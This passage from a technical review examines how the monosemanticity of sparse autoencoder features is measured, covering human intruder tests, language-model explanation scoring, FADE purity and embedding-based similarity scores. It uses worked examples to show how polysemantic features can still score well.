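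The study assumed, without testing, that SAE features are monosemantic. Models whose features fire in small regions of an image scored higher, but a feature can cover a large region and still represent one concept, such as grass. A low click score is therefore weak evidence that a feature responds to several concepts.

Another large study measured something closer to monosemanticity. For *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), 71 crowd workers compared 1,000 pairs of units, with three answers per pair. They saw the 16 images that most activate each unit and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". In 79% of cases, the majority agreed with a score computed from the similarity of the images. Agreement was about 56% when the two units' scores were nearly equal and above 90% when they were far apart. However, the question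 favours narrow concepts, because close-ups of koalas look more alike than vehicles do, even if "vehicle" is also a single concept. It also leaves out images that activate a unit less strongly than the top 16.

### Finding the odd one out

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted a task that researchers had used since 2009 to check whether the words in an automatically generated topic belong together. The rater sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and tries to identify the one that does not, called the intruder. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose wanted a task that needs no written explanation of the feature, because a score based on an explanation also depends on how good the explanation is, and because people may grasp a pattern that they cannot easily put into words.

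Each text is 32 tokens long. The four activating texts come from the same decile of the feature's activations, ranked by strength. The intruder activates other features but not the one being scored. Marks show the rater which tokens activate the feature, and the intruder has a similar number of marks on random tokens. A feature's score is the rater's accuracy averaged over the deciles, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

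Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, and rated 56 features themselves. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest decile. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. If raters guess at random whenever they don't recognise the pattern, 65% accuracy means they recognise it in about 56% of items.

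Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the same task with 50 items per feature. It ranked the features in nearly the same order as people did (Spearman correlation 0.85). Its scores were mostly lower than theirs, which Paulo and Belrose consider a good sign because it suggests the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, averaged only 27%. On a separate set of 40 features, two human raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and of 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. A strong language model can therefore replace human raters for ranking features, but its raw accuracy understates how many features people would understand.

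The human evidence is limited. The raters had designed the task and knew that the intruder's marks were random. They usually saw only 10 to 20 items per feature. With 15 items, the score of a feature whose true accuracy is 65% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so it is imprecise. The average over 56 features is more precise, but they all come from one small model and one SAE design.

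### How a feature with two concepts can pass

A more basic problem is that a polysemantic feature can score well on this task. Suppose a feature fires equally often and equally strongly on Arabic text and on lists of car prices. The intruder resembles neither concept, so a rater who recognises both looks for the text that matches none of the others, and guesses if two texts fit that description.

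| The four activating texts | Probability | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All on one concept | 1/8 | 100% |
| Three on one, one on the other | 1/2 | 50% |
| Two on each | 3/8 | 100% |
| **Expected accuracy** | | **75%** |

This is higher than the human raters' average of 65%. If car prices make up only a tenth of the activating texts, expected accuracy rises to 85%, which Paulo and Belrose would class as a very high degree of interpretability. Expected accuracy falls to 56% with three equally common concepts and to 46% with four. The score drops as the number of concepts grows, but a middling score could come from a feature with a few clear concepts or from one with a single concept that is hard to recognise.

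Drawing all four texts from one decile can hide a second concept. If the feature fires strongly on Arabic and weakly on car prices, most items will contain only one of the two, and the rater can find nearly every intruder. Paulo and Belrose ran a variant that can expose the second concept, in which all five texts activate the feature but one comes from a different decile. If a feature is monosemantic and binary (it signals only whether its concept is present), activation strength should carry no information about the text, and accuracy should stay near the 20% expected from guessing.

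Llama 3.1 70B, rather than people, did this version of the intruder test. It found the intruder 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest decile of activations and one from the weakest, but only about 13% of the time when four came from the weakest decile and one from the strongest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot be both binary and monosemantic.

Features may instead be monosemantic but graded, so that a feature for anger, for example, fires more strongly on angrier text. Paulo and Belrose expected such features to give similar results in both directions, but the results differed. A likely reason is that the weakest activations come from a mixture of texts. A judge can spot one stray text among four similar ones, but may pick the wrong text when the other four are all strays. The difference is consistent with either extra concepts or noise at low activation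 strengths.

The word "most" is also slightly stronger than the data support. The average could be 51% if the judge always found the intruder for 39% of features and guessed on the rest. Perfect detection is unlikely, so the share of features that depart from the binary, monosemantic pattern is probably larger, but the average alone does not determine it.

### Removing cues from the items

The random marks in the intruder are another possible weakness, because a rater who doesn't understand the feature might still notice that they look misplaced. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) measured this problem in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*. Boltz-1 predicts the structure of proteins, so their items are stretches of 33 amino acids instead of texts. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and had no human raters.

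Jedryszek and Crook centre their activating stretches on the point where the feature fires most strongly. When the intruder's marks are random, a simple rule that uses only the positions of the marks, choosing the stretch whose centre is unmarked, finds the intruder 80.4% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook therefore copied the intruder's marks from a real activation pattern of the same feature, taken from a stretch that the judge does not see. The same rule then scored 20.4%, almost exactly chance. The 80.4% figure depends on the centring, so it cannot be applied to the SmolLM2 results, but it shows that matching only the number of marks can still leave the intruder identifiable from their positions.

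Other details of the set-up affected the scores. On 20 features that detect one amino acid, the judge averaged 17% when it could write only 16 tokens and 97% when it could write 512. Without these control features, the first result would have looked like evidence that the features were uninterpretable. In the main test, accuracy rose from 28% when the intruder came first in the list to 40% when it came last. Random ordering keeps this bias from favouring particular features but adds noise.

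Even with the better marks, the judge seems to have relied on which amino acids were marked. It averaged 34.3% over 141 features, while a rule that compares only the marked amino acids averaged 36.3%. The rule also reached 50% on 16 of the 17 features where the judge did. In the 150 items where the intruder and the other stretches had the same most common marked amino acid, the judge scored 15.3%, no better than guessing. It had been instructed to consider amino-acid identity first, which probably strengthened this tendency.

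A feature can legitimately represent an amino acid, so passing in this way is not an error. But several of the 17 features fire on their amino acid only in particular places, such as where a protein binds zinc, and the task gave no evidence that the judge recognised those contexts. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same marked amino acids as the activating examples. For a language model, the equivalent intruder would contain the same marked words in a different context.

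## Language models as judges of written explanations

People can rate a few hundred units, but some SAEs have a million features, so researchers usually automate the work with two language models. One, the explainer, reads texts that activate a unit and writes a short description of what they have in common. The other, the judge, uses that description to predict the unit's activity on other texts. The automated interpretability score measures how well the predictions match the unit's real activity. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced the method and used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model.

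The score directly measures how accurate an explanation is. Researchers often also treat an accurate explanation as evidence that the unit responds to one concept. This inference needs separate justification, because an explanation can be accurate enough to score well while leaving out one of the unit's concepts, and a unit that responds to only one concept can have a bad explanation.

### From activating texts to a score

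Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded when each SAE feature fired. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, the explainer, 40 activating texts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. The judge then received the explanation and a different set of texts, without the activations. In their main tests, 100 of these texts activated the feature, ten from each decile of strength, and 100 did not.

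What the judge has to predict depends on the score. In simulation, the method of Bills and colleagues, the judge predicts how strongly the unit fires on every token, typically on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}} .$$

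Perfect predictions score 1 and chance predictions score 0. Suppose a feature fires on 4 of 100 tokens, always at the same strength. Three are in Arabic text and one is in a list of car prices. If the explanation is "Arabic text" and the judge picks out only the three Arabic tokens, the correlation is 0.86.

Neurons did badly on this test. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work, those in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL scored 0.147 on average. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions whose activity the judge could predict well, and those averaged 0.718. One would expect such a gap if concepts lie along directions that combine multiple neurons, but the search optimised the score itself, which would favour the directions anyway.

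Simulation handles outliers poorly because, as Zhang and Wang point out, Bills and colleagues sort activations into equal intervals scaled to the unit's maximum. If a feature usually fires at strengths between 1 and 9 but once reached 100, all its ordinary activations fall into the lowest of ten intervals. Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost between $3,600 and $18,700 by simulation but $588 by detection, a simpler test.

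In detection, the judge answers yes or no: does this text activate the feature? Paulo and colleagues report accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of texts. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, report the AUC, which is the probability that a random activating text gets a higher prediction than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC reduces to

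$$\tfrac12\,(\text{share of activating texts judged correctly} + \text{share of non-activating texts judged correctly}).$$

With equal numbers of both kinds of text, this equals accuracy, and chance is 0.5. The choice of texts matters more. Van der Ben and colleagues use only the ten most strongly activating texts, which can hide a weaker second concept, whereas Paulo and colleagues use texts from ten deciles, which would include it.

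Fuzzing is a variant of detection in which the judge sees texts with some tokens marked as activating and decides whether the marks are correct. The score is again accuracy or AUC, with chance at 0.5 for a balanced test. Paulo and colleagues confirmed this by substituting random explanations, which had a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection.

Purity reverses the roles. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, have the judge rate how clearly each text expresses the concept in the explanation: not at all (0), partly (1) or clearly (2). They discard the partial cases and rank the remaining texts by how strongly they activate the unit. Then they lower a threshold through the ranking one step at a time. At step $j$, $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the unit's precision and recall if only the texts above the threshold count as activating it. Purity is the average precision,

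$$\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j ,$$

which is 1 if every concept text activates the unit more strongly than every other text. For a random ranking it is roughly the share of rated texts that express the concept. A purity of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance if half the texts express the concept, but far above chance if 1% do.

### Two concepts in fourteen texts

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight quality measures for SAEs, includes a small version of detection. It samples 1,000 features from an SAE. For each feature, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini writes an explanation based on the texts that activate it most strongly and others drawn with probability proportional to activation. The model then uses the explanation to judge whether each of 14 unlabelled texts activates the feature: 10 random texts, 2 that activate it most strongly and 2 drawn in proportion to activation.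 The score is the share of the 14 that it judges correctly.

Suppose again that a feature fires on Arabic text and on lists of car prices, and that its explanation is "Arabic text". Three of the four activating texts are in Arabic and one is a price list. None of the 10 random texts activates the feature. A judge that applies the explanation perfectly gets only the price list wrong, for a score of 13/14, or 0.93. This score is less impressive than it looks, because the explanation "never fires" would score 10/14, or 0.71, on the same texts. If the activating and non-activating texts each counted for half the score, the two explanations would score 0.875 and 0.5.

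A feature that responds only to Arabic would also score 0.93 if the judge made one mistake, so the score can't distinguish the two features. Averaging over 1,000 features makes the SAE's overall score more precise, but doesn't show whether the lost points came from extra concepts or from the judge's mistakes.

A weaker concept may not lower the feature's score at all. If a third of the activating texts are price lists, and they activate the feature half as strongly as the Arabic texts do, the two strongest texts will both be Arabic. Each of the two texts drawn in proportion to activation has a 20% chance of being a price list, so there is a 64% chance that neither is. In that case the feature scores 14/14. The same sampling also makes the explainer less likely to be shown price lists.

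The explainer can also raise the score by naming both concepts. "Arabic text or lists of car prices" would score 14/14. Paulo and colleagues describe a real feature like this. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described the feature in terms of buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range of activations, it added "buff" and "Buffy", the television character, and the score rose to 0.93. The second explanation scored higher because it included the meanings that make the feature look polysemantic. Puri and colleagues accept that, under their own method, a feature may encode entirely unrelated topics as long as its description covers all of them.

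Another problem is that the random texts rarely include near misses. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but a random text is unlikely to contain "stop" at all, so the judge has few chances to produce a false positive. Paulo and colleagues note that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so random texts are a poor test of whether a feature depends on context. They suggest using texts that activate similar features instead.

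Yes-or-no scores also ignore how strongly a feature activates. For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang wrote explanations that swapped what activates the feature strongly with what activates it moderately. Their three-passage ranking test scored the correct explanation higher than the swapped one for all 80 features. Prediction in intervals did so for 67, and yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22.

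### Different scores for the same explanation

Paulo and colleagues computed five scores for the same 800 explanations of features from Gemma 2 9B. Three were simulation, detection and fuzzing. The fourth, an embedding score, was based on how similar an explanation and a text are according to a small text-comparison model. The fifth, a surprisal score, was based on whether the explanation makes activating texts easier for a language model to predict. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection. The correlation was only 0.44 between detection and simulation, and 0.15 between simulation and surprisal.

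One feature scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. Its explanation described verbs that link a subject to additional information. When the word "is" was marked in a sentence, the judge correctly accepted it. Without the marks, the judge had to decide which sentences activate the feature, and the explanation was little help because so many sentences contain a linking verb. The judge rejected some sentences that activate the feature and accepted some that do not.

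Another feature, for web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognise a marked link but not predict which parts of the link activate the feature. In both cases the explanation was too vague for one of the tasks, so the disagreement between the scores is not evidence for a second concept.

People's ratings of 81 of the explanations correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. This supports using a language model in place of a human judge. But people rated how well an explanation fitted particular texts, so their ratings don't validate the inference that a feature with a good explanation responds to a single concept.

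These results come from 2024 models, and the explainers had already improved by then. In 2023, OpenAI reported that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. But Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a person's.

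A stronger judge did not remove the disagreements. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama with Claude as the judge for simulation on 100 features, the correlation between simulation and detection rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, probably because the two tasks test different things. Later studies have not always used stronger models. SAEBench and FADE relied mainly on GPT-4o mini, and van der Ben and colleagues used it alongside Google's Gemini Flash, describing both as small models below the frontier.

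Stronger models would make fewer mistakes, but they would not fix the 14-text test, where 0.93 is already the score with a perfect judge. A stronger explainer could make the problem worse, because it would be more likely to mention the price lists, and the two-concept feature would then score 14/14. As explainers improve, a high score becomes better evidence that the explanation is complete but weaker evidence that the unit is monosemantic.

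### Three reasons for a low score

A low score can mean that the unit is polysemantic, that the explanation is poor or that the judge is poor. Researchers can tell these causes apart by changing the unit, the explanation or the judge while keeping the other two fixed.

The same feature can score very differently depending on its explanation. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on text about food, often leftovers. Given examples from the whole range of activations, the explainer wrote a confused explanation about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. When it was given only the examples that activated the feature most strongly, it correctly described the feature as responding to food, and the score rose to 0.89. In the "buffer" case, however, the wider range of examples gave the better explanation, so neither way of choosing examples is always best.

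Purity scores also depend on the explainer, the model that writes the explanations. Puri and colleagues scored SAE features for Gemma-2-2B using explanations from six models. Average purity was 0.35 with the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, which often failed to produce answers in the right format. It was 0.61 with the 3B version and 0.73 with GPT-4o. When they used one explanation method for both, neurons in the same language model averaged 0.61 and SAE features 0.69. Replacing a small explainer with a large one changed purity more than replacing neurons with SAE features did. Researchers who compare neurons and features using different explainers could easily attribute the effect of the explainer to the SAE.

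Which features seem interpretable can depend on which model explains them, even when the explainers are of similar size. Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini explain the same features, with Gemini Flash as the judge in both cases. Stable differences between features accounted for 75% of the variance in detection scores on one language model and 85% on another, but only 48% and 29% of the variance in purity scores. Much of the apparent difference in purity between features therefore depended on which model wrote the explanation. Scores also vary between runs with the same explainer.

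Researchers can test the judge by comparing its ratings with those of a stronger model. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the standard, although its ratings may also be wrong. GPT-4o mini agreed with it on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the concept, 79% of those it rated as clear examples and 45% of the partial cases. Even 7% disagreement on unrelated texts is important, because it amounts to some 16,000 of about 243,000 texts, and there were fewer than 20,000 clear examples. The purity calculation excludes the texts that GPT-4o mini rated as partial, but any unrelated texts that it rated as clear would count as examples of the concept.

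Another check on the judge is to include control features whose concept is known, as Jedryszek and Crook did in the intruder task.

If a unit still scores badly with a good explainer and a good judge, polysemanticity becomes more likely, but the unit may instead be easier to describe by its effect on the output than by the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires in contexts where such words are likely to come next, and these contexts have no simple description. The feature scored only 0.6 on detection. An explainer given only the input would miss its effect on the output.

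### Using several scores to diagnose the problem

FADE is an attempt to identify the cause of a mismatch by combining purity with three other scores. One is clarity, for which a language model writes new texts that fit the explanation. Puri and colleagues then compare how strongly the unit responds to these texts and to random natural ones:

$$\big|\,2\,\Pr(a_{\text{concept}} > a_{\text{other}}) - 1\,\big| .$$

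This score is 1 if every concept text activates the unit more strongly than every other text, and 0 if the order is random. The formula takes the absolute value because a neuron may signal a concept by becoming less active. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts that the judge has rated. Faithfulness measures how much more often the model writes about the concept when researchers change the unit's activation. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which replaces free-text explanations with a structured language, adopted all four scores.

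Different mistakes can produce different combinations of clarity, responsiveness and purity scores. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". Clarity was low because texts about belts in general do not activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity were high because the explanation was close enough to fit the natural texts that activate it. Another explanation was too broad, which lowered responsiveness and purity. A third matched its feature's main concept but had low purity, and Puri and colleagues concluded that the feature was clearly polysemantic.

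Purity can reveal a second concept when responsiveness does not. Suppose that, of 1,000 rated texts, 10 are in Arabic, 10 are price lists and 980 are neither. A feature fires on both the Arabic texts and the price lists, but its explanation is "Arabic text".

| Order of activation | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Price lists stronger than Arabic | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Arabic and price lists alternate | 0.99 | 0.61 |
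| Arabic stronger than price lists | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Responsiveness is always high because the 980 other texts dominate the comparison. Purity falls when price lists rank above Arabic texts, but it is perfect in the last row, where half the texts that activate the feature are still price lists. This case may be common in practice, because explainers often work from the strongest examples and so tend to describe the strongest concept. Low purity can therefore expose a second concept, but a feature with high purity may still respond to a weaker one that the explanation leaves out.

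Puri and colleagues also used FADE to check simulation scores. Among Llama 3.1 8B neurons with published explanations, they compared the top tenth by simulation score with the whole sample. The top tenth had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness, and its purity was lower, so selecting neurons by simulation score did not select for monosemanticity in this sample. The explainer had been trained on explanations that did well on simulation, which may have optimised it for that score at the expense of the others.

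Different scores can also rank whole dictionaries differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores generally rose as SAEs became wider. Puri and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and found lower scores for the wider one, with clarity falling from 0.57 to 0.46 and purity from 0.69 to 0.66. They suggest that features in the wider dictionary represent finer distinctions, which are harder for the explainer to put into words. Both results could be right, because a test against random texts would rarely penalise a slightly inexact explanation, whereas clarity does.

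FADE also does not solve the problem of granularity. If the explanation were "algebra" instead of "Arabic text", and the price lists were replaced with geometry, every number in the table would stay the same, but the low purity might only mean that the explanation is too narrow.

The next step is to look at the texts that didn't fit and revise the explanation. OpenAI's researchers did something similar in 2023, when they raised simulation scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and having it revise its explanations in light of the activations. The revised explanation could be "mathematics" for the algebra feature, but it would have to be "Arabic text or lists of car prices" for the Arabic feature. Both revisions would improve the score, so the evidence for polysemanticity is that the second one needs an "or" to join two unrelated things.

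## Similarity among the inputs that activate a unit

The inputs that activate a monosemantic unit should resemble one another, whereas those that activate a polysemantic unit should fall into separate groups. Several scores test this without a written explanation of the unit. Most use an embedding model, a network trained to turn images or texts into vectors so that similar inputs get similar vectors. They measure the similarity of two inputs by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

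### Averaging over pairs of images

Pach and colleagues proposed the MonoSemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the study in which crowd workers compared pairs of units. They embed a large set of photographs, usually with the image model DINOv2, and compute the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair. They then rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. The score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled activations:

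$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}.$$

Suppose a feature fires at full strength on two photographs of parrots, whose similarity is 0.8, and at half strength on a photograph of a ruler, whose similarity to each parrot photograph is 0.1. The pair of parrots has a weight of 1 and the other two pairs have a weight of ½ each, so the score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45. Images that don't activate the feature don't affect the score. The ruler lowers the score even though it activates the feature more weakly, which is an advantage over tests that use only the strongest examples and would miss it.

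A low average similarity can have more than one cause. Suppose a feature fires equally on many parrots and many rulers. If two images of the same thing have a similarity of 0.6 and a parrot and a ruler have a similarity of 0, the average is about 0.3, because about half of the pairs show the same thing. A feature that fires only on vehicles would get the same average if photographs of vehicles had an average similarity of 0.3.

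Broad features tend to score low in practice. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which the first few features must reconstruct the activations on their own and so tend to represent broad concepts. On photographs of living things, the three features in the first group averaged 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the last and most specific group. The low score could mean that the broad features mix concepts, or that each represents one concept that covers very different-looking species.

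At the other extreme, a very narrow feature can get a perfect score. If only two images activate it, its score is the similarity of that pair, so two near-identical photographs are enough. This may be why the best feature scored 1.00 at every layer tested when the SAE was 64 times as wide as the layer.

Sparser SAEs also scored higher. The average score rose from 0.07 with 50 active features per image to 0.37 with one, while explained variance fell from 75% to 31%.

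### How the embedding model changes the score

The main objection is that some embedding models produce vectors that all point in roughly the same direction. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average cosine similarity between photographs in three models. It was 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, 0.33 for BLIP2, and 0.52 for CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A unit that responds to photographs at random would therefore score about 0.5 under CLIP.

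Pach and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this inflation in their appendix, where they scored the same units with two embedding models. Neurons in the last layer of a CLIP model averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. Features from an SAE four times as wide as the layer averaged 0.19 and 0.61. The features' advantage over the neurons was 0.18 with DINOv2 and 0.13 with the smaller CLIP model, so the choice of embedding model changed the advantage much less than it changed the raw scores.

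The neurons' scores also vary very little, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002 under DINOv2. This is probably because an ordinary neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so rescaling puts a typical image near the middle of the range instead of at zero. Suppose a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on ten photographs of parrots and around 0.5 on 990 other images. Pairs of parrot photographs then supply only about 0.04% of the total weight, and the score is almost exactly the average similarity of the whole collection. A neuron could therefore be highly selective for parrots and still get this score. The gap between neurons and SAE features partly reflects how often each kind of unit is at zero.

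Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that sparsity has a similar effect on a different measure. They trained SAEs on embeddings of satellite images and counted how many of 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water and cropland, each feature matched. The features matched far fewer groups than the original embedding dimensions did, even when the decoder directions were random and only the encoder was trained. They conclude that this difference comes from sparsity, whereas accurate reconstruction requires a learned dictionary. SAE features may likewise have higher MonoSemanticity scores than ordinary neurons mainly because they are sparse.

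Inflation matters less for ranking units within one model, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. When Pach and colleagues grouped pairs of units by the gap between the two scores, replacing DINOv2 with CLIP changed agreement with the crowd workers by at most six percentage points in any group. Overall agreement is 83% in the published version of the study and 79% in an earlier version.

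Scores are harder to compare across papers because researchers use different embedding models. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses MetaCLIP, while *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses whichever model's embeddings the SAE was trained on. The second choice is partly circular. A feature's activation depends on how far an embedding extends along the feature's encoder direction, so the images that activate it most already have something in common in that space, whatever they show.

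Text creates another problem, because a feature may respond to one word while the embedding reflects the whole passage. Paulo and Belrose encountered this with example embedding scoring, which they proposed as a cheap alternative to intruder detection, the task of finding the one text that doesn't activate a feature. They take a set $E^+$ of texts that activate the feature, a set $E^-$ of texts that don't, and one further text of each kind. For the further activating text $q$, they compute

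$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q,e)-\sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q,e)\right),$$

and for the further non-activating text they compute the same difference with the two sets swapped. The score is an AUC calculated from these differences.

The scores correlated at only 0.48 with people's accuracy at intruder detection, compared with 0.84 for a language model doing the same task. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the embedding model, which has only 22 million parameters and gives little weight to the tokens that activate the feature. But detection scores, which require a much larger model and a written explanation, correlated only slightly better, at 0.50.

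A feature that fires on both Arabic text and lists of car prices could pass the test even with a perfect embedding model, because a new Arabic text will resemble half of the texts that activate the feature and almost none of the texts that don't.

### Counting shared features instead

Filus and Pokuciński's alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs no embedding model. It describes each image by the set of SAE features active on it and tests whether images that activate the same feature also share other features. The name comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose index of similarity between two sets $A$ and $B$ is

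$$T(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B|+\alpha\,|A\setminus B|+\beta\,|B\setminus A|}.$$

The numerator counts the features that the images share, and the last two terms count those found in only one image. Filus and Pokuciński set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1. If features 1, 2 and 3 are active on one image and features 1, 2 and 4 on another, the images share two features and each has one of its own, so the index is 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

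They count each feature as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. To score a feature, they average the index over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which that feature is active. This seems to be enough pairs, since the mean score rounded to 0.084 in all ten repeated runs on one SAE.

The score assumes that images sharing one concept also tend to share related ones. In Filus and Pokuciński's example, a feature for bird wings often fires alongside features for beaks and feathers. But a feature for "red" would fire on fire engines, tomatoes, sunsets and dresses. If each image has ten active features and two red images share only "red", the index is 1/(1 + 9 + 9), or about 0.05.

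A polysemantic feature that responds equally often to islands and to musical instruments can score higher than the feature for red. If two islands share five of their ten features, as do two instruments, while an island and an instrument share only the feature being scored, the index is 5/15 for matching pairs and 1/19 for mixed ones. The average is about 0.19, almost four times the score of the feature for red. Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score especially for natural images, where concepts tend to have a consistent context, but colours, textures and other concepts that appear in many settings are exceptions. The MonoSemanticity score has the same problem if the embedding model is one where colour has little effect on the embeddings.

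The score also depends on sparsity. Any two images compared share at least the feature being scored, so the lowest possible index is 1/19 with ten active features per image but only 1/127 with 64. Filus and Pokuciński found that Top-K SAEs limited to ten active features scored significantly higher than less sparse ones, and the higher minimum may account for some of that difference. Duplicate features can raise the score too. If five copies of "red" always fire together, two images that share no other features have an index of 5/15 instead of 1/19. Filus and Pokuciński suggest also checking how much the embeddings of the activating images vary, to guard against such cases.

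They compared the two scores across 18 SAEs for each of three models, using each model's own embeddings for the MonoSemanticity score. The rank correlation between the scores was above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 DINOv3 SAEs. For CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90, which they attribute to CLIP's vectors pointing in similar directions. That can't be the whole explanation, because among CLIP SAEs of the BatchTopK design, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.35 with ten active features and 0.87 to 0.90 with 64, although the embedding model was the same. Noise may also contribute, since with only ten active features per image, adding or removing one shared feature changes the index considerably.

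Some individual cases do favour the Tversky score. It was 0.05 for a DINOv3 feature that fires on animals, textures, boats and food, and 0.12 for a feature that fires on islands and musical instruments. The MonoSemanticity score was around 0.3 for both, but higher for the first. Filus and Pokuciński also tested how well each score predicts the effect of deleting features, but they did not compare the Tversky score with human judgements.

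### Looking for separate groups

An average similarity of 0.3 can come from two tight groups of inputs or one loose group, so some researchers look for the groups themselves. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) takes the 50 image patches that most activate a channel (the same neuron applied at every position in the image) of an image classifier. It embeds the patches with CLIP and sorts them into two to five clusters, choosing the number that best separates the patches. Its polysemanticity index combines three measurements.

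The first, $S$, measures how well the clusters separate. If $a_i$ is a patch's average distance to the others in its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the patch contributes

$$\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

A patch at distances of 0.2 and 0.5 contributes 0.6, and $S$ is the average over all patches. The second measurement, $Q$, is the normalised mutual information between clusters and image labels, which is 1 if they correspond exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The third, $D$, tests whether each cluster is easy to name. For each cluster, Gupta and Kumar compare its average embedding with 1,602 written prompts and subtract the second-best similarity from the best. $D$ is the average of these differences.

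They then compare each measurement with values from randomised data, which have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat S=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S-\mu_S)/\sigma_S}},\qquad \mathrm{PSI}=\hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D.$$

A measurement at the chance level becomes 0.5. The index is the product of the three values, so a channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.125, and the index is high only when all three values are high. A high index indicates polysemanticity, unlike a high value on either of the two scores above.

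A channel that responds only to dogs could still form clusters by breed, which would raise $Q$ if the labels distinguish breeds. $D$ is meant to exclude such cases, and it was low for one channel that fires on dog faces. But the formula does not compare the clusters with one another, so two clusters that both match "dog" unusually well would give as high a value as one matching "dog" and one matching "car".

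The randomised data for $S$ also have a problem. Gupta and Kumar describe generating them by rotating all of a channel's embeddings together, which leaves every distance unchanged. $S$ should therefore stay the same too, apart from any randomness in the clustering. Yet they report that $\hat S$ alone perfectly separates real channels in the last stage of the network from randomised ones, with an AUC of 1.00. Either the experiment used a different procedure from the one described, or the result reflects something other than cluster structure. The AUC of 0.99 for the full index is uncertain for the same reason. The comparison also uses randomised data rather than channels known to be monosemantic, so it doesn't show that the index can tell polysemantic channels from monosemantic ones.

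The rankings are also unstable. The ranking from 40 patches had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original ranking from 50. When Gupta and Kumar replaced the text encoder behind $D$, the new values of $D$ for 200 neurons had a correlation of 0.21 with the old ones. They also swapped patches in and out of images to test whether the clusters affect the channel's activation, but this doesn't resolve the instability of the ranking.

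### Describing each group in words

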